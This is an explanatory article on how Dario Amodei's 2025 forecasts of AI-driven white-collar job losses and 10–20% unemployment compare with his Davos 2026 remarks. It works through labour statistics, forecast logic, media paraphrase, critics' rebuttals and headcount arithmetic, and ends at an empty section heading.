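# How Dario Amodei's Davos 2026 unemployment figure compares with his 2025 job-loss forecasts

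## Amodei, the unemployment rate and the kinds of claim a forecaster can make

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. He was previously vice-president of research at OpenAI, now a competitor. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs (junior office and professional work) and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that 10% unemployment might accompany economic growth of 5 to 10%. Whether he had lowered his figure depends partly on what the unemployment rate counts, and partly on what a speaker commits to by saying "could".

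People both listen to Amodei and distrust him on this subject because his company builds the technology. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* ranks Anthropic among the leading AI companies, alongside OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which carried the 2025 warning, noted that Amodei had spent that same day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code. A warning that software can do a junior analyst's job also advertises the software to employers. Amodei raised this objection himself in the interview, saying that critics tell him "You're just hyping it up" and that he would like them to ask what follows if the warnings are right.

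The suspicion has not gone away. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* (2026), a summary of the Davos interview, argued that hype and gloom both attract investors' money. When Amodei proposed new regulation in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected more accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance, or that it used frightening scenarios as marketing. But in the 2025 interview, Amodei suggested a "token tax" on companies like his own, which would take perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, and he pointed out that this was against his economic interest. None of this settles whether his numbers are accurate, but a motive to exaggerate is a reason to check them, and claims about unemployment are easier to check than most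 claims about AI.

### What the unemployment rate counts

The US government calculates its unemployment rate from a monthly household survey, not from benefit claims. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, the survey has run since 1940 and samples about 60,000 households. It covers people aged 16 and over who are neither on active military duty nor living in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. The Bureau's *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* gives the rules for sorting them into three groups.

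A person is employed after as little as one hour of paid work in the survey week. A person is unemployed if he or she had no work that week, was available for it, and made at least one active effort to find it in the previous four weeks, such as sending an application or calling a recruiter. Reading job advertisements without answering any is not enough. (Workers on temporary layoff who expect a recall count as unemployed without searching.) Everybody else is outside the labour force, which consists of the employed and the unemployed together. The rate is then

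unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100.

*The Employment Situation — May 2025* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025) reports 7.237 million unemployed people in a labour force of 170.510 million, or 4.2%.

In the 2025 interview, Amodei imagined a booming economy in which "20% of people don't have jobs". Taken literally, that is about half the actual share. In May 2025, 59.7% of the surveyed population had a job, so about 40%, or some 110 million people, did not. Only 7.2 million of them were unemployed. The rest were outside the labour force because they were retired, studying, ill, looking after family or had given up looking for work. Amodei almost certainly meant an unemployment rate of 20%, since he gave a range of 10 to 20% in the same interview. That rate is a percentage of the labour force, not of the whole surveyed population, so it should not be compared with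 the 40%.

The definition also leaves out some of the harm. If 10 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed, the rate is 10%. If four of them stop looking for work, they no longer count as unemployed or as part of the labour force, so the rate falls to 6 ÷ 96, or about 6.3%, although nobody has found a job. A graduate who sends fifty applications without success and then enrols in law school leaves the count in the same way. A paralegal who loses her job and then drives a delivery van for a few hours a week counts as employed.

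The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation — January 2026* (2026) reports that 5.8 million people outside the labour force wanted a job that month. The Bureau also publishes a broader measure, U-6, which adds people who want work and have looked for it in the past year but not in the past four weeks, and part-time workers who would rather be full-time. The Joint Economic Committee's *Employment Situation* (2026) lists U-6 at 8.0% that month, against an official rate of 4.3%. AI could therefore do a good deal of harm to junior office workers while the official rate hardly moved. A pandemic or a banking crisis can also push the rate past 10%, so Amodei's figure could prove correct for reasons unrelated to AI.

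### How high 10% and 20% are

The unemployment rate was much the same on both occasions. It was 4.2% in May 2025, later revised to 4.3%. When Amodei spoke at Davos, the newest figure was 4.4%, for December, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation — December 2025* (2026). By October 2026 the rate was 4.1%, according to the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026). Unemployment of 10% would be more than double the rate in May 2025 or at the time of Davos, and 20% would be between four and five times as high.

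| Date | US unemployment rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 24.9% | Great Depression; average for the year, a later estimate |
| December 1982 | 10.8% | Just after the recession of 1981–82 |
| October 2009 | 10.0% | Just after the recession of 2007–09 |
| April 2020 | 14.8% | Pandemic shutdowns |
| May 2025 | 4.2% | Month of the first statement |
| December 2025 | 4.4% | Newest figure at the time of Davos |

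Sources differ by one or two tenths of a percentage point on some of these figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment in October 2009* (2009) put the rate for that month at 10.2%, while RealPage's *U.S. Unemployment Surpasses Post-War Peak* (2020) gives 10%. The Bureau recalculates its seasonal adjustments at the end of every year and revises about five years of figures. Differences of this size do not matter for a forecast of 10 or 20%.

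The figure for 1933 is much less reliable, because the monthly survey did not yet exist. In *Labor Force, Employment, and Unemployment, 1929-39*, Stanley Lebergott subtracted his estimate of employment from his estimate of the labour force, which left 12.83 million unemployed out of 51.59 million, or 24.9%. He cautioned that slight errors in either estimate could produce large errors in the unemployment figure. Lecznar, Romero and Sarte (2012), in *Are Depression-Era Employment Swings Overstated?*, argue that the standard series exaggerates the swings because it inferred missing employment data from output, which rises and falls more sharply than employment. Their own estimate for 1933 is 19.2%. If they are right, the top of Amodei's 2025 range is slightly worse than the worst year of the Depression, but on the standard figure it is a few points lower.

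The two ends of that range are very different. US unemployment reached 10% at the bottom of two bad recessions within living memory, but it has never reached 20% since comparable monthly data began in 1948. The highest rate in that period was 14.8%, in April 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Rates During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021).

How long unemployment stays high matters as much as how high it rises, and Amodei did not say in either statement how long it would last. After April 2020 the rate fell by 6.4 percentage points in four months, as employers called furloughed staff back. It fell more slowly after the 2007–09 recession, and Lecznar and colleagues note that it stayed above 8% from February 2009 until August 2012. Jobs taken over by AI would presumably not come back as furloughed jobs did, so the slower recovery looks like the closer comparison,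 though that is a guess about the mechanism that the historical figures cannot confirm.

The four past peaks show how large Amodei's numbers are, but they are not precedents for how unemployment would reach those levels. All four came during a slump or within months of its end, and slumps hit manual workers hardest. In 1940, with the Depression barely over, the unemployment rate was 19.5% among non-farm labourers and 2.4% among professionals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Labor Market During the Great Depression and the Current Recession*. Amodei describes something close to the opposite, with office workers losing their jobs first while the economy grows fast.

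No official statistic measures the other half of the 2025 warning, about entry-level white-collar jobs, because the category has no official definition. People explain it by example, and their examples differ. Axios listed technology, finance, law and consulting. In the same article Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, defined it by age, as administrative, managerial and technical jobs held by people under 30. Aneesh Raman of LinkedIn had written about the bottom rungs of the career ladder, naming junior software developers, junior paralegals and first-year law associates. His definition is by seniority, so it excludes a 28-year-old manager whom Bannon's would include.

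The closest official figures do not fit well either. The Bureau's monthly summary gives an unemployment rate for people with a bachelor's degree (2.6% in May 2025), but only for those aged 25 and over, so it misses most new graduates. It also counts "new entrants", unemployed people looking for their first job, but these include school-leavers who want shop work. Anyone testing whether half of these jobs have gone must first decide which jobs to count, and two careful economists could choose differently and reach different conclusions.

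### Forecasts, warnings and possibilities

A well-defined figure such as "unemployment of 10%" can appear in a forecast with a probability, a warning with a date, or a claim that such a rate is possible. These claims differ greatly in strength, and different evidence would count against each.

If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, a dry day does not prove her wrong, because she gave it a 30% chance. Her longer record can show whether her forecasts are reliable. Over a hundred days on which she said 70%, it should rain on about seventy, and if it rains on only forty she is overconfident. A single day can still be used to compare her with another forecaster. If a colleague said 20%, he gave a dry day a probability of 0.8 and she gave it 0.3, so a dry day favours his forecast over hers by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. There is no run of a hundred similar cases for AI and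 mass unemployment, so one outcome could support only this weaker kind of comparison, and only if somebody had stated a probability beforehand.

A mechanic who tells a customer "those brakes could fail within the year" has given a warning with a deadline but no probability. If the brakes last, he can truthfully reply that he only said "could". But the warning was meant to get the customer to pay for new brakes, so it implied that the danger was large enough and near enough to act on. Evidence can count against that implication before the deadline, for example if another garage measures the brake pads and finds plenty of wear left in them. It also counts against the implication if the brakes last the year, and more so if the mechanic says the same thing to every customer and nobody's brakes ever fail.

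Amodei's statement of May 2025 has this form, with an outer limit of May 2030. A calm labour market after one year rules out only the fastest version of the warning, but each further calm year counts more heavily against it, since the same upheaval would have to fit into less time. If 2030 passes without that upheaval, nobody will be able to work out how wrong he was, because someone who privately put the chance at 15% and someone who put it at 80% could both have made the same statement.

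The possibility claim commits the speaker to the least. For example, someone who says that a person can get a pay rise and still be poorer at the end of the year means only that the two can go together, perhaps because the rent went up by more. The claim has no date or probability, and a year in which the speaker gets a rise and ends up richer does not refute it. One real case would prove it, but disproving it requires showing that the combination cannot occur, either because the arithmetic forbids it or because some mechanism always prevents it. The lack of a precedent therefore does not refute the claim that 10% unemployment can accompany rapid growth. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* reports that Amodei himself acknowledged the lack of a precedent at Davos and said this time might differ because the technology is so disruptive.

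One person can hold all three kinds of claim at once. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening by 2030 also thinks it possible, but someone who thinks it possible need not give it a particular probability or date. A speaker who issues a dated warning one year and says only that something is possible the next has therefore not contradicted himself. He may have changed his mind, or he may have said less. We can't tell which from the number alone, and reports of what he said often blur the difference. The Slashdot summary of the Davos interview opens with the claim that Amodei "predicted a future" of strong growth, but a few lines later, where the 10% appears, the wording is that there "could be" such a future.

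## The 2025 forecasts: half of entry-level office jobs and 10 to 20% unemployment

Axios published the 2025 forecast on 28 May 2025, after an interview at Anthropic's San Francisco office. The article's opening sentence gives three numbers (half of entry-level office jobs, 10 to 20% unemployment, and one to five years), but none of them is in quotation marks. The reporters wrote that sentence themselves and attributed it to Amodei.

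### Amodei's words and the reporters' words

| Part of the Axios article | Whose words |
|---|---|
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Reporters' paraphrase |
| Unemployment could rise to 10–20% | Reporters' paraphrase |
| This could happen in one to five years | Reporters' paraphrase |
| 20% of people have no job while the economy grows by 10% a year | Amodei, quoted |
| That scenario is "very possible" | Reporters |
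| The job losses would be a "bloodbath" | Reporters |
| Companies stop hiring, stop refilling posts, then replace staff | Reporters, on what "Amodei and others" fear |
| Companies will move from assisting workers to automating their jobs | Reporters |
| That move could take "a couple of years or less" | Amodei, quoted |
| AI companies could pay a tax of perhaps 3% of revenue | Reporters' paraphrase |
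| The government would redistribute the money | Amodei, quoted |

The Axios paraphrase is probably accurate, since interviewers put the numbers to Amodei several times in the following months and there is no sign that he ever corrected them. But it leaves the timing unclear. He may have meant that unemployment could reach 10% within a year and 20% within five, or that it could land anywhere in that range at any time in the period. The two readings would lead to very different expectations for 2026.

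Amodei's quoted remarks are more confident than the paraphrase but less specific. He said most workers "are unaware that this is about to happen", which is stronger than the paraphrase's "could", but he gave no number for "this". The only unemployment figure in his own words is 20%, in a future where cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and the budget is balanced. He gave no date or probability for that future. In the quotation, then, he described 20% unemployment only as a possibility, and the dated warning depends on the paraphrase.

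The quotation also shows that Amodei was already describing very fast growth alongside mass unemployment eight months before Davos, whether or not the two can occur together.

### How the jobs would disappear

The reporters described a chain of events. AI companies keep improving their models until these match or beat people at more and more tasks. The government says little, because it worries about losing ground to China or about alarming workers, and most of the public pays no attention. Then, "almost overnight", employers notice how much money they could save. They stop creating new posts, stop refilling the posts that people leave, and finally replace the staff they still have with agents. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a whole piece of work by itself, such as writing a program or dealing with a customer's complaint.)

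Amodei may well have told the reporters all of this, but they quoted none of it. The next day, on Anderson Cooper's CNN programme, he gave his own explanation of why junior staff would suffer first. In CNN's (2025) transcript, he says that the models were about as good as a smart high-school student a couple of years earlier and had since reached the level of a smart college student. That put them level with the people companies hire straight from college. Maruf, in *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview*, quotes his examples of the work such people do: summarising documents, turning a pile of sources into a report, and writing computer code.

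The order of the last three steps means that hiring would fall long before layoffs rose. A company that stops creating and refilling jobs does not dismiss anyone, but it harms people looking for their first job. Axios reported that its own managers had to explain why AI could not do a job before they got permission to hire for it.

Most of the article's other examples were layoffs, which come at the end of the chain. Microsoft was cutting 6,000 jobs, Walmart 1,500 and the security company CrowdStrike 500. Together that is about 0.005% of the US labour force, and Axios quoted only CrowdStrike as giving AI as a reason. The reporters had also talked to scores of chief executives, and wrote that every one of them was working out how AI could displace staff. That is better evidence, though it doesn't show whether employers would manage to do it.

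The step Amodei dated in his own words is the move from augmentation, where AI helps a person do a job, to automation, where AI does the job. He gave it "a couple of years or less", which from May 2025 would be May 2027 at the latest. Duffy's *Why this leading AI CEO is warning* reports Amodei's estimate that in May 2025 about 60% of people were using Anthropic's models to augment work and 40% to automate it, and that the automation share was growing.

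This part of the forecast soon looked plausible. In September 2025, Rogelberg (2025), in *Anthropic data confirms Gen Z's worst fears about AI*, reported new Anthropic figures showing that businesses were using its technology mainly to automate tasks. The figures do not reliably show a change since May, because Amodei's split then was for people using the models, while the September finding was for companies, which may have leaned towards automation all along.

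Automating tasks is also much easier than eliminating jobs. By November Claude was helping to write 90% of Anthropic's code, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, and the company still had more than 2,000 employees. Anthropic was growing extremely fast, so it is not a typical employer. But if a company can automate most of its programming and still need its staff, a forecast of job losses has to explain why automating work would eliminate jobs. The only reason Amodei gave in the Axios interview was the speed of the change.

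### The token tax

Amodei's proposed 3% "token tax" would work like a small sales tax. A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one, that AI companies use to measure and charge for model use. The government would redistribute the money "in some way", but Amodei did not say who would receive it. He also expected taxes on "people like me".

The Axios reporters added that such a tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. A 3% tax would raise $1 trillion a year only if AI companies had annual revenue of about $33 trillion, more than the US economy produced in 2025. The tax would have raised very little at the time. In a podcast interview that July, Amodei put Anthropic's revenue at perhaps $4.5 billion (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). A 3% tax on that comes to $135 million, or about $19 for each of the 7.2 million Americans who were unemployed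 when he made the proposal.

So the tax would cover the costs of mass unemployment only if AI had already taken over a huge part of the economy. He may have had that scenario in mind, but the money would arrive late. If employers stopped hiring graduates in the second year and AI revenue became enormous only in the fifth, the government would need another source of money for the years between.

Amodei continued to suggest a tax for the rest of the year, but in less specific terms. He told Cooper that he "wouldn't exclude" a levy on AI companies, and in September he said that "maybe you might want to" tax them. He didn't give a rate either time.

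### The forecast from May to December

On the day the warning appeared, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, explained it on television in MSNBC's *A 'white-collar bloodbath'* (2025). Amodei appeared on CNN on the evening of 29 May, where Cooper, rather than Amodei, stated all three figures in his introduction. Cooper then asked Amodei how soon half of entry-level office jobs might disappear and unemployment might reach 10 to 20%.

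Amodei did not name a date. He talked about how fast the models were improving and said that the exact impact was "hard to estimate". When Cooper read out the scenario with 10% growth and 20% of people out of work, Amodei replied, "That's exactly what I was getting to". He also allowed that things might turn out fine if policymakers worried about the problem and acted, in which case "maybe we can prevent it".

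Duffy and Maruf both quote remarks that are missing from the transcript, so CNN evidently recorded more than it broadcast that evening. But Duffy credited the unemployment figures to the Axios interview, not CNN's, and Maruf wrote that Amodei had no exact timeline for when the jobs would disappear.

News outlets soon changed the forecast when they repeated it. CNN (2025) headlined a clip of the interview with the claim that AI could wipe out "all" entry-level white-collar jobs. By August Fortune (2025) had him predicting the loss of half of all white-collar jobs, without "entry-level". In September Axios (2025) also dropped "entry-level" when describing its own story, though it kept the word "possibility". If, for example, one white-collar job in five is entry-level, half of the entry-level jobs is 10% of all white-collar jobs, so dropping "entry-level" makes the forecast five times as large.

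Amodei discussed his certainty about the forecasts most fully in the July podcast interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Kantrowitz mentioned the forecast about half of entry-level office jobs in his first question, but neither man mentioned an unemployment rate. Amodei described his warnings as extrapolations "where no one can be sure". He thought the technology was fairly predictable, but how quickly companies would adopt it was much less so. He saw a 20 or 25% chance that the models would stop improving at some point in the next two years, and said all his warnings would then look "totally silly".

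If a stall would make the warnings look silly, and he thought a stall had at least a 20% chance, he can't have given the job losses much more than an 80% chance. He could have given them a much lower chance, since they also require employers to move quickly, which he found hard to predict.

Amodei also explained why the lack of visible damage did not reassure him. If something doubles every six months, it is only one-sixteenth of its full size two years beforehand, because two years is four doublings. An effect that was going to add 10 percentage points to unemployment in 2029 would have added about 0.6 of a point by 2027, and hardly anybody would notice. The arithmetic is right, but his evidence for doubling came from the models' abilities and Anthropic's revenue, and job losses need not follow the same curve. The argument also makes the warning hard to test early, because the labour market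 would look quiet shortly before a disaster and would look the same if no disaster were coming.

Amodei discussed the subject again on 17 September, in an on-stage interview with VandeHei in Washington. According to Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025), he said that nobody could be sure of the outcome, but that it was "likely enough to happen that we felt there was a need to warn". This is closer to a probability than anything in the May article, though Amodei still did not give one.

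Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25% that day. He was answering a question about p(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity, so the 25% is not an unemployment forecast.

The reports from Washington do not repeat the range of 10 to 20%, but they do repeat the time frame. In its newsletter that afternoon, Axios (2025) wrote that Amodei thought the government might have to support white-collar workers whom AI displaces "in the next one to five years", the same wording as in the May article four months earlier. Counted from the Washington event, the five years would end in September 2030 instead of May 2030. Anyone checking the forecast should keep to the May date, because restarting the count each time someone repeats the forecast would keep postponing the deadline.

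Cooper interviewed him again for *60 Minutes*, the CBS programme, in November. According to CBS News's written account, Amodei believes AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and "spike unemployment" within five years. The account gives no unemployment rate and omits the one-year lower end of his earlier timeframe. The claim about half the jobs is again in the reporter's words. CBS quotes Amodei as saying that "without intervention, it's hard to imagine that there won't be some significant job impact".

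He sounds more certain there than he did in May, but about a much weaker claim. "Some significant job impact" could mean a bad few years for law graduates and an unemployment rate of 5%. He attached the condition to this modest statement, but others have moved it to the larger forecast. Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs* quotes the same interview on how good AI models already are at much of what junior consultants, lawyers and financial staff do. It then puts "without intervention" before the loss of half of entry-level office jobs, the 10 to 20% unemployment and the one-to-five-year timeline, as if Amodei had made the whole forecast conditional in one sentence.

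It is also unclear what the intervention would be. On CNN in May, Amodei hoped that action might prevent the job losses. In Washington, he expected the government "to step in" during the transition and "provide for people", which assumes that the losses happen. The token tax would likewise support people without jobs rather than prevent the losses. He offered less on prevention. He told citizens to learn to use AI and asked lawmakers to pay attention, and Anthropic published data on how people use Claude. The Axios reporters, who had heard his proposals at length, wrote that none of them would change the outlook they had described.

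Because Amodei warned of what would happen without intervention, his forecast is harder to judge afterwards. If Congress does nothing and unemployment stays low, he can't use that condition to defend the forecast. But if Congress pays for a large retraining programme and unemployment stays low, he could say that the warning worked, which would be very hard to disprove.

In December, at the New York Times DealBook Summit, Amodei again argued for government help. eWeek's *Anthropic Boss Warns AI Job Losses Are Coming* quotes his concern that some people compare AI with the internet or telecommunications and assume that "the market will figure it out". The headline of Axios' *Anthropic CEO* (2025) shows that he now called for retraining too. eWeek, rather than Amodei, brought up his earlier warning, describing it as one about "half of all entry-level jobs" and omitting "white-collar".

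### The charge of hype

Critics accused Amodei of advertising and of having no evidence for his numbers, and they often conflated the two accusations.

CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* (2025), a newsletter column from 30 May, made both accusations. The columnist asked readers to imagine the head of a soda company announcing that soda was about to ruin the world economy, and wondered why people listen when the head of a technology company does the same. Anthropic had released a new version of Claude days before. The columnist also pointed out that Amodei "didn't cite any research or evidence" for the 50% figure.

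Tracey Follows, a futurist whom Duffy consulted, called the warning "part truth-telling, part reputation management", with some market positioning and political influence. She added that the warning protects Anthropic whatever happens, and that if unemployment does reach 20%, the company can say it told everyone.

Amodei's answer that a tax on AI companies would cost him money has some merit, but less than it seems to. Every American competitor would presumably pay the same 3%, so Anthropic would not fall behind them, and the companies could pass part of the cost on to customers.

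The complaint about evidence was fair, whatever Amodei's motives. He did not show in any of these interviews how he had arrived at a half, or at 10 to 20%. He told Kantrowitz that Anthropic backs up its economic claims as best it can, and mentioned its council of economic advisers, its research grants and its Economic Index, which tracks what people use Claude for. The index shows which tasks people hand over to AI, but it does not count jobs. Estimating an unemployment rate from it would also require a model of how employers behave, and Amodei did not offer one in 2025.

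Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave the best-known rebuttal in Paris on 11 June. When a journalist asked him about the predicted loss of half of entry-level office jobs, he replied that he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). He accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Huang said some jobs would become obsolete but many new ones would appear, because "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people".

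Huang also had an interest in the dispute. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run on, so it gains from having more of those companies, and Amodei had been asking the US government to restrict chip exports to China. Huang exaggerated Amodei's position when he described it as a claim that "everyone will lose their jobs". Economists have a more careful version of Huang's argument about productive companies, but he stated it as a rule without explaining why it would hold for a technology that can also do the new jobs. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban made a similar argument from history. The CNN column quotes him recalling that office technology once displaced more than two million secretaries, and predicting that new companies would raise total employment. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Huang disputes Anthropic CEO's claim*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had criticised Amodei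 that same week.

Anthropic replied to Huang at once. Without giving any numbers, a spokesperson told Nolan that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs. Amodei himself replied in the July podcast, calling Huang's accusation "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He was answering the charge that he wanted to control the industry, though headlines made it easy to think he was defending the jobs forecast. The two men never argued in public that summer about whether half was the right number.

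In the same interview, he questioned his critics' motives. By his estimate, about $20 trillion of capital stood to gain from building AI as fast as possible, while Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, and other executives and government officials attacked him every time he raised the risks. The word "doomer" made him angrier. He said his father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later, so he did not need anyone to explain the value of faster science to him. This makes it more believable that he means what he says, though sincere forecasts are often wrong.

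He came closest to conceding this in the November interview with CBS. Asked about the accusation that Anthropic's warnings were "safety theater", he said that people could already check some of the company's claims and that the rest would depend on the future. He added, "we're not always gonna be right, but we're calling it as best we can".

After that broadcast, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) found very little evidence that the forecast was even remotely likely. It also quoted a calculation meant to show that the outcome would not be so terrible, in which losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal "only about six weeks of normal labor-market churn", the constant movement of people out of jobs and into others. The comparison is misleading because employers normally refill most of the jobs people leave, so the number of jobs hardly changes, while in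 Amodei's scenario the jobs disappear.

Huang still disagreed in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he called talk of losing 50% of entry-level jobs "ridiculous" and, without naming Amodei, blamed chief executives with "a God complex". This time he also estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the last few years. That would equal about 0.3% of the US labour force. The estimate counts jobs gained without subtracting jobs lost or never advertised, so it can't show that Amodei was wrong about the total.

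## How many jobs must disappear for unemployment to reach 10% or 20%

Axios reported in one sentence that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and that unemployment could rise to between 10% and 20%. Most readers will assume that the first would cause the second. It could do so only if there are enough entry-level office jobs, and the article did not give their number.

### The headcount

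The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.2 million unemployed people in May 2025, or 4.2% of a labour force of 170.5 million. If the labour force stayed the same size, a 10% rate would mean 17.1 million unemployed people, 9.8 million more than in May 2025. A 20% rate would mean 34.1 million, or 26.9 million more. The Bureau's *Employment Situation Summary* (2026) puts the October 2026 rate at 4.1%, and starting from that rate would add only about a quarter of a million people to either increase.

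If the losses come only from entry-level office jobs, and half of those jobs go, then

rise in the rate = (share of displaced workers who stay unemployed × half the number of entry-level white-collar jobs) ÷ labour force.

"Displaced" here includes people who would have been hired for a job that no longer exists. The result is a fraction, so 0.05 means a rise of 5 percentage points.

Unemployment rises most when the share is 1, meaning that nobody who loses a job finds other work or gives up looking. Even then, losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would bring unemployment to 10% only if the economy had 19.6 million such jobs to begin with, and to 20% only if it had 53.7 million. *US Jobless Rate Unchanged at 4.2%* (Ferreira, 2025) reported total employment of 163.3 million that month, so the second number is about a third of all jobs in the country.

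A total of 53.7 million junior office workers is unrealistic. In 2025 about 56.2 million American workers were under 35, according to annual figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That includes people in every kind of job, such as cooks, builders and lorry drivers, and nearly all of these workers would have to be junior office workers to reach 53.7 million.

### How many entry-level white-collar jobs there are

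The occupations that people usually give as examples employ surprisingly few people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* lists about 2.3 million software developers, programmers, accountants, financial analysts, management consultants, lawyers and paralegals under 35 in 2024. If AI eliminated all of their jobs, rather than half, and none of them found other work, unemployment would rise from 4.2% to 5.6%.

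A sensible estimate has to include many less prominent jobs. On the day the warning appeared, Sloan (2025), in *What do people do all day?*, complained that Axios had never said how many entry-level white-collar jobs exist. To show that the losses could be estimated, he guessed that 10% of about 40 million professional jobs were entry-level and calculated that losing half of those would eliminate 2 million jobs. This rough estimate is probably too low because it leaves out managers and clerical staff.

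The highest published figure comes from a critic of Amodei's warning, the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF. Its *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026) puts the entry-level jobs he warned about at less than 15% of the labour force, but does not explain where that figure comes from. ITIF calculates that losing half of them over five years would mean about 2.6 million losses a year, which implies 13 million losses out of 26 million jobs.

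Bureau of Labor Statistics age figures allow a rough check, using age as a stand-in for seniority. If white-collar work means management, professional and office-support jobs but not sales, the figures put the number of white-collar workers at 6.4 million under 25 and 26.5 million under 35. The second number is close to ITIF's. If half of those aged 25 to 34 are under 30, about 16.4 million white-collar workers are under 30, which is roughly the group Steve Bannon had in mind.

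Age is a poor guide to seniority. The count for under-35s includes a 33-year-old finance director but leaves out a 45-year-old who has just retrained as a paralegal. The professional category also covers nurses, teachers and social workers, and few people have them in mind when they talk about AI and office jobs. In 2024 about 7.3 million people under 35 worked in health-care professions, education and social services. Excluding them lowers the count for under-35s to about 19.2 million. Losing half of those jobs would bring unemployment to 9.9%, just below the bottom of Amodei's range.

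The table uses Sloan's guess as the low case, white-collar workers under 30 as the middle case and ITIF's figure as the high case. The last three columns give the unemployment rate after half the jobs have gone.

| Case | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Jobs lost | All displaced workers stay unemployed | Half stay unemployed | 19.3% stay unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 million | 2 million | 5.4% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
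| Middle | 16.4 million | 8.2 million | 9.1% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| High | 26 million | 13 million | 11.9% | 8.1% | 5.7% |

Only one of the nine results reaches 10%. It combines the largest estimate of job losses with the assumption that none of the 13 million people affected finds another job. In the high case, about three-quarters of those 13 million would have to be unemployed at the same time for the rate to reach 10%.

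### Finding other work, or giving up

The 19.3% in the last column comes from government data on people who recently lost their jobs. Every two years the government asks people whether they have lost a job in the past three calendar years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them or abolished their position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 7.4 million such people for 2023 to 2025. In January 2026, 67.6% had another job, 19.3% were unemployed and 13.1% had left the labour force.

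Office workers who lost their jobs were about as likely as other workers to find new ones. Among people who lost a job they had held for at least three years, 65.3% of those from management and professional work had found another, almost the same share as in factory and transport work. Only about half of those who moved from one full-time job to another earned as much as before, and the unemployment rate does not measure that loss of pay.

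The survey is an optimistic guide to a wave of AI job losses because the job seekers it covered were looking while unemployment was low, and most of them could look for the same kind of job at another firm. A junior analyst could not do that if every firm had automated the work.

Older surveys give some idea of how much a weak job market matters. In January 2014, after the slow recovery from the 2007–09 recession, 61% of long-serving workers who had lost their jobs had found new ones, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sixty-one percent of workers displaced in 2011–2013 were reemployed in January 2014* (2014). The figure was 70% in January 2020, according to the bureau's *Seventy percent of workers displaced from 2017 to 2019 were reemployed* (2020). Even if all of the other 39% in 2014 had been unemployed, applying that share to the high case would give an unemployment rate of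 only 7.2%.

New jobs can also appear where forecasters of job losses did not look. Mandel (2025), in *Why AI Is Not About to Kill the Job Market*, replied to Amodei with the example of online shopping, which people had expected to destroy retail employment. Retail sales jobs fell by 15 to 20%, but total employment in shops, warehouses and local delivery rose by a million between 2017 and 2024. The example is fair, but online shopping created work packing and delivering parcels, and it is less obvious what work a legal-research program would create for paralegals.

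Other displaced workers stop looking for work, as some factory workers did after 2000. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that manufacturing lost 3 million jobs between 2000 and 2006, 18% of the total, yet unemployment averaged only 4.6% in 2006. Some of the workers had moved to lower-paid jobs and others had retired early. In the high case, AI would eliminate more than four times as many jobs in a similar period, so other industries would have to absorb far more people.

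Young people who aren't hired may drop out of the count in the same way, as Anthropic points out in a study of AI's effects on the labour market.

### Why the speed matters

The formula assumes that all the losses happen at once, but the warning gave a range of one to five years. Suppose that 13 million jobs go and that everyone affected takes exactly a year to find another. If the losses happen evenly over one year, all 13 million people are unemployed at the end of it and the rate is 11.9%. If they happen evenly over five years, only 2.6 million of those people are unemployed at any time and the rate is 5.8%. For the rate to reach 10% in the five-year case, people would have to spend nearly four years looking for work.

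ITIF calls losses of 2.6 million a year manageable, using the same comparison with normal churn that the magazine Reason quoted. A better comparison is the government's count of displaced workers, which was about 2.5 million a year for 2023 to 2025. The high case would therefore roughly double the normal rate of displacement if its losses were spread over five years, and would add more than five years' worth of displacement if they all came in one year.

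So the short end of Amodei's period matters more to the unemployment figure than it first appears. Mandel thought the whole period far too short, because companies usually take years to adopt a new technology fully. If he is right, the same number of jobs could disappear with much less unemployment at any one time.

### What could make the rise larger

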